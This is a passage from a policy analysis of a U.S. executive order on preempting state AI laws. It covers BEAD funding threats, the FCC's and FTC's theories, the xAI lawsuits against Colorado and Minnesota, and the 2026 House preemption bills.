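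West Virginia is among the states with the most to lose from section 5(a) relative to their budgets. Its leftover BEAD money is roughly $570 million, or about 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget. The threatened loss would have to exceed $2 billion to reach 10 percent. The comparison also makes the states' case look stronger than it is, because BEAD money is a one-time payment while Medicaid money arrives every year.

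Bullock thought the condition was arguably coercive, but given McGrail's figures, that claim is weak against section 5(a) alone. It would be stronger if several agencies withheld discretionary grants from the same state over the same law. For BEAD, the states' best argument remains that Congress never gave NTIA this power.

### The FCC's authority over AI

A federal regulation can preempt state law only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. The White House wants the FCC to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would displace state transparency laws. FCC chairman Brendan Carr had earlier said the agency was "taking a look" at whether the Communications Act would allow this.

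That statute lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model isn't one. Bullock found no other power the FCC could use. The Biden administration had tried to require developers of advanced models to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, but it acted through a Commerce Department bureau that has traditionally exercised that power. Bullock knew of no comparable authority for the FCC.

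The FCC could offer a broader reading of its statute, as it has before, often without success. Courts are now less receptive because the Supreme Court has ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, and the major questions doctrine would count against such a large claim of new power. Bullock reports that Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption, reviewed the precedents and called the effort "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Harold Feld of the consumer group Public Knowledge essentially agreed. The FCC route looks like the weakest in the order, since both a supporter of preemption and a critic reject it.

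Because section 6 requires only a proceeding, the FCC can comply without claiming any power over AI.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC has a better starting point, because its ban on deceptive practices covers most businesses, including AI companies. In July 2026 it proposed the statement Trump had requested, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In its announcement, the FTC said Colorado's AI law was "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

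The law firm Arnold & Porter explains the FTC's reasoning in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC starts from the premise that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim to give accurate answers. A company that secretly steers answers toward some other goal may therefore deceive consumers. Under this reasoning, complying with a state law is no excuse, and a state law that required the deception would conflict with federal law, which would override it.

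The weak point in the argument is its claim that state laws "required" deception. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability by describing its system truthfully, provided the disclosure is prominent and persistent. A developer could therefore adjust hiring software to reduce a gap between groups, clearly tell everyone who relies on the rankings, and obey a state's discrimination law without deceiving anyone.

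Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC could respond by relying on the other kind of conflict, obstruction of a federal law's purpose. The agency might argue that discrimination laws push developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully, which makes deception more likely. That argument would go well beyond the FTC's past practice. As far as Bullock could tell, the agency had never used its deception ban to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

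Bullock argued that nothing in Colorado's 2024 act required an untruthful output. The law that replaced it covers automated systems that "materially influence a consequential decision" (Alston & Bird, 2026). The FTC also objects to the new law, because a developer might be liable when a customer uses its product to discriminate. The answer about disclosure applies to the new law too.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. They also disputed the idea that states distort a neutral, truthful output, because developers of language models have to choose which answers to reward in training and so no unaltered version exists. This second argument is persuasive for chatbots but less so for a system that reads medical scans, where the groups accept that accuracy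 has a clear meaning.

They object on First Amendment grounds that the FTC would judge which viewpoints count as accurate. A later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That defense would be good in a case about a false advertisement but weaker if the agency objected to a model's answers.

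Bullock notes that even a final policy statement generally cannot preempt state law on its own. Companies could cite it in lawsuits, but a court would still have to accept the theory.

### Deterrence without a court victory

A funding condition can hurt states even if a court would have struck it down. Bullock considers section 5 the part of the order with the most potential to affect state AI legislation, because the threat of losing grants could lead some states to abandon their AI bills. He adds that the prospect of losing BEAD money, or waiting years for it, could discourage states even if they would eventually win in court. Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff who advises investors, gave states a "material chance" of winning but thought they might forgo suing to get their money sooner, according to Broadband Breakfast. Conway agreed, saying that states have historically put up with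 conditions they dislike.

Bullock quotes the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who observed during the moratorium fight that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it. If they are right, the funding condition would have the least effect on the states whose laws worry AI companies most. It would work better on states like West Virginia, where $570 million is too small a share of the budget to count as coercion under *NFIB* but is still a lot to risk over one AI bill.

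These predictions date from the weeks around the signing, before any state had lost money. Levin expected states to press the Commerce Department to define "onerous" so narrowly that most of their laws would stay off the list, which would be easier than suing or repealing those laws.

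## Did the order lead to the national law that ITIF wanted?

Castro expected the order to put pressure on Congress, but that depended on federal agencies carrying out the order's threats against the states. The Justice Department took the first step on 9 January 2026 with a memo that set up the AI Litigation Task Force. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) reports that the department referred questions to the memo and declined to say more.

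### The agencies' record

The Commerce Department had the central task, because its list of onerous state AI laws would determine which states lost broadband money and when the FCC had to act. On 19 February two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to include Colorado's AI law and New York's RAISE Act. They argued that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national regulator".

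Lutnick's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 10 February had already shown how little the department had settled. He said the administration would spend the leftover BEAD money "according to the statute". When Senator Chris Van Hollen asked how the order fitted with that statute, Lutnick said he was not "sufficiently familiar to answer", S&P Global reported.

The Commerce list, the BEAD notice and the FTC's policy statement were all due on 11 March. More than a month later, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* found that the agencies had not completed or publicly announced any of them. A White House official promised more progress in the following weeks and months.

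The law firm Jenner & Block, in the Japanese version of *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), told clients in May that Commerce had still not published its evaluation. The FCC therefore had no deadline yet for opening its proceeding. NTIA had also delayed its guidance on the leftover BEAD money. It is unclear whether Commerce published the evaluation later. Some websites treat the work as finished. AI Law Wiki's *News March 11 2026* (2026) describes the findings of a Commerce assessment and says the FTC issued its statement on 11 March, but both reports are wrong.

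The FTC released its statement on 1 July, sixteen weeks late, and only as a proposal, which did not bind any state or company. The commissioners approved it by 2 votes to 0 and took public comments until 31 July. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the comments would help the agency "formulate a final policy".

### Colorado rewrites its law

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April over its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the department's request as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

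In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) alleged that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, and by exempting discrimination meant to advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination". It did not use the argument about interstate commerce that had dominated debate over the order. The department did not say whether the case was part of the Task Force's work, and Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that it did not respond to a question about a link to the Commerce review.

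Three days later, a federal magistrate judge temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing the law. The state attorney general and xAI had asked for the pause together, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The judge did not rule on whether the law was constitutional.

State lawmakers introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI persuades the court to delay it. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments. A Denver employer that uses software to rank job applicants must still tell them beforehand. If the software materially influences a rejection, the employer must explain the decision within 30 days. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as that is commercially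 reasonable.

Federal pressure probably had some effect on Colorado's new law. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that the law omits the diversity provision the Justice Department had challenged. But Polis called the original law complex when he signed it in 2024 and spent the next two years urging legislators to revise it. The replacement followed recommendations from a group he convened in fall 2025, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026). Businesses had also lobbied hard against the old law. Colorado would quite likely have narrowed it without the order, though perhaps not in the same two weeks.

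Colorado's rewrite of its AI law did not satisfy the administration either. The FTC's July proposal targets the revised law, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

### Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification"

xAI brought a similar case against Minnesota in July, three days before a new state law took effect. The law bars the owners of websites, apps and software from letting users make realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate body parts when the original photo did not. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000. The bill had passed the state Senate unanimously and lost only one vote in the House, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment and makes a company liable for a user's image even if the company neither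 knew of it nor intended it.

On 18 August, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. According to Constantin, the department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's anti-nudification law on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He called the constitutional questions "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota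 law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so there is no way to tell whether the Justice Department's arguments mattered. No court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

The filing also bears on the assurances that the administration would leave child safety laws alone. Minnesota defended its ban partly as a response to a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material made with AI tools such as xAI's Grok Imagine, but that protective purpose did not keep the department out of the case. Pfefferkorn had expected federal officials to spare state laws on such material, though her reasoning does not cover Minnesota's law, which puts the burden on AI companies.

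### Whether the funding threat deterred states

The clearest evidence of deterrence comes from Missouri. In April some state lawmakers hesitated to advance an AI bill because they feared losing $900 million in leftover BEAD money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026), which cited the Missouri Independent. NTIA had not yet said which laws would count as onerous, so the lawmakers couldn't know whether their bill would cost the state anything. Bullock and Levin had predicted roughly this effect, and it came without a list, a notice or a lawsuit. But the article describes only some legislators' worries and does not establish that the threat killed the bill.

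Axios reported that White House staff were also calling legislators in Republican states to seek changes to AI bills the staff disliked. It described the result as a "whack-a-mole approach" in place of a national policy.

These efforts did not stop states from passing AI laws. Six months after the order, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, that states were "increasingly" regulating AI while Congress had stalled. The new bills were narrower than earlier ones, covering matters such as how chatbots treat children and how employers use AI. Levy traces this change to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader bills they thought too hard on the industry, so the narrower bills are weak evidence of deterrence.

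Connecticut, by contrast, passed a broad law, SB 5. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Governor Ned Lamont in May to veto it, but he signed it. CCIA reported on 1 December that state AI regulation had grown during 2026 (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). CCIA wants federal preemption, so it has a reason to stress that growth, but the Associated Press had found the same trend in June.

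The continued lawmaking kept ITIF's main argument alive, because Congress still had a patchwork to fix.

### The White House recommendations and Castro's response

The order's most direct step toward a national law was to require a legislative recommendation. The White House released that recommendation, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 20 March. It is a four-page list of priorities rather than a draft bill. It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and not to create a new federal body to regulate AI.

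The White House wanted to bar states from regulating AI development, unduly burdening people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it, and penalizing a developer because someone else broke the law with its model. States would keep their zoning powers, control over their own use of AI, and "laws of general applicability", including those that protect children and consumers.

A law of general applicability covers everyone who does a certain thing, whatever tools they use. For example, Colorado could keep enforcing a state ban on racial discrimination in hiring against an employer that discriminates with software. Colorado's new rules on notices and human review apply only when a business uses automated decision technology, so Congress could preempt them if it considered the burden undue. Congress would be more likely to preempt Minnesota's ban, which is written for AI tools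 and penalizes their owners for images that users make.

Castro welcomed the recommendations the day they were released, calling them the agenda "Congress should have been pursuing all along". He considered the case for preemption their most important part and asked for a "light-touch national framework" that would let states enforce generally applicable laws. He also praised the White House for preferring parental controls to "sweeping age verification requirements". The White House did ask Congress for some age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, but suggested mild ones, such as a parent's confirmation.

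### The House bills

Congress did not turn the recommendations into law. The most developed attempt was a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it with four colleagues on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have displaced for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy AI.

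According to Trahan's office, the laws affected would have included California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data and part of its law on watermarking AI content. The draft would also have "federalized" the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would instead have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards.

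The draft was stricter on large developers than "light-touch" might suggest, but its critics objected mainly to the preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would replace the minimum protections that states now provide with a federal maximum. His group was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it did not justify stopping states from writing their own safeguards.

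On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It covers only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, a threshold meant for the largest systems. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that changes this clause to floor preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not yet public ten days later.

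| Proposal in 2026 | State rules it would displace | State rules it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March | AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and all regulation of AI development | Generally applicable laws, zoning, a state's own use of AI |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Laws specifically on model development, for three years | Laws on the use or deployment of AI |
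| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July | New obligations on AI developers in three areas | AI laws on other subjects |
| Trahan's revision, November | Weaker rules in those three areas | Stricter rules in those areas, and AI laws on other subjects |

There is little evidence that the order led to these bills. Obernolte presented the June draft as a response to the rapid advance of a "critical technology", and Trahan cited threats to security, safety and jobs. In the statements Roll Call quoted, neither mentioned the lawsuits or the broadband money. Republicans had also tried to pass preemption twice before Trump signed the order. The order may have kept the subject on the agenda, but each House proposal displaced less state law than the one before it.

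### Why a federal floor would leave the patchwork in place

ITIF objects that states have different rules for the same technology. A federal floor removes only the differences below the minimum it sets. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident. A state could no longer allow 30 days, but New York could keep the 72-hour deadline that Lee objected to in 2025, and another state could choose 24 hours. A developer working nationwide would have to follow the strictest state's rule on each point or run several procedures at once. It would also have to watch every legislature for changes, much as it does now.

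A federal floor could still help companies somewhat. Some states might accept it and stop writing their own standards, and common definitions would make the remaining state laws easier to compare. But a floor would not require states to stop writing their own standards or to use the same definitions.

The FRONTIER Act's narrow scope would limit its value to ITIF even if Trahan restored the original clause. Lee worried about startups having to follow dozens of state frameworks, but few startups train models above the bill's threshold. She also objected to an Illinois bill on businesses that use "high-impact" AI, which falls outside the three areas in section 9(b). Colorado's rules for employers would also remain. Castro's March statement came before both House bills, so ITIF might still prefer a limited federal law to none.

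CCIA wants wider preemption, and its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that would come from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers preemption of state AI laws in general, so it doesn't measure what a floor for a handful of large developers would save.

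The broader version became less likely when Democrats won a majority in the House in the November 2026 midterms. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to start again. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new members to want heavier regulation but notes that Trump can veto it. Democrats would have to support any bill that blocks stricter state laws, and their lead negotiator in the House has just moved away from that approach. If a bill only set a minimum standard, Trump, who asked in March for one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones", would have to sign it, or Congress would need enough votes to override him.
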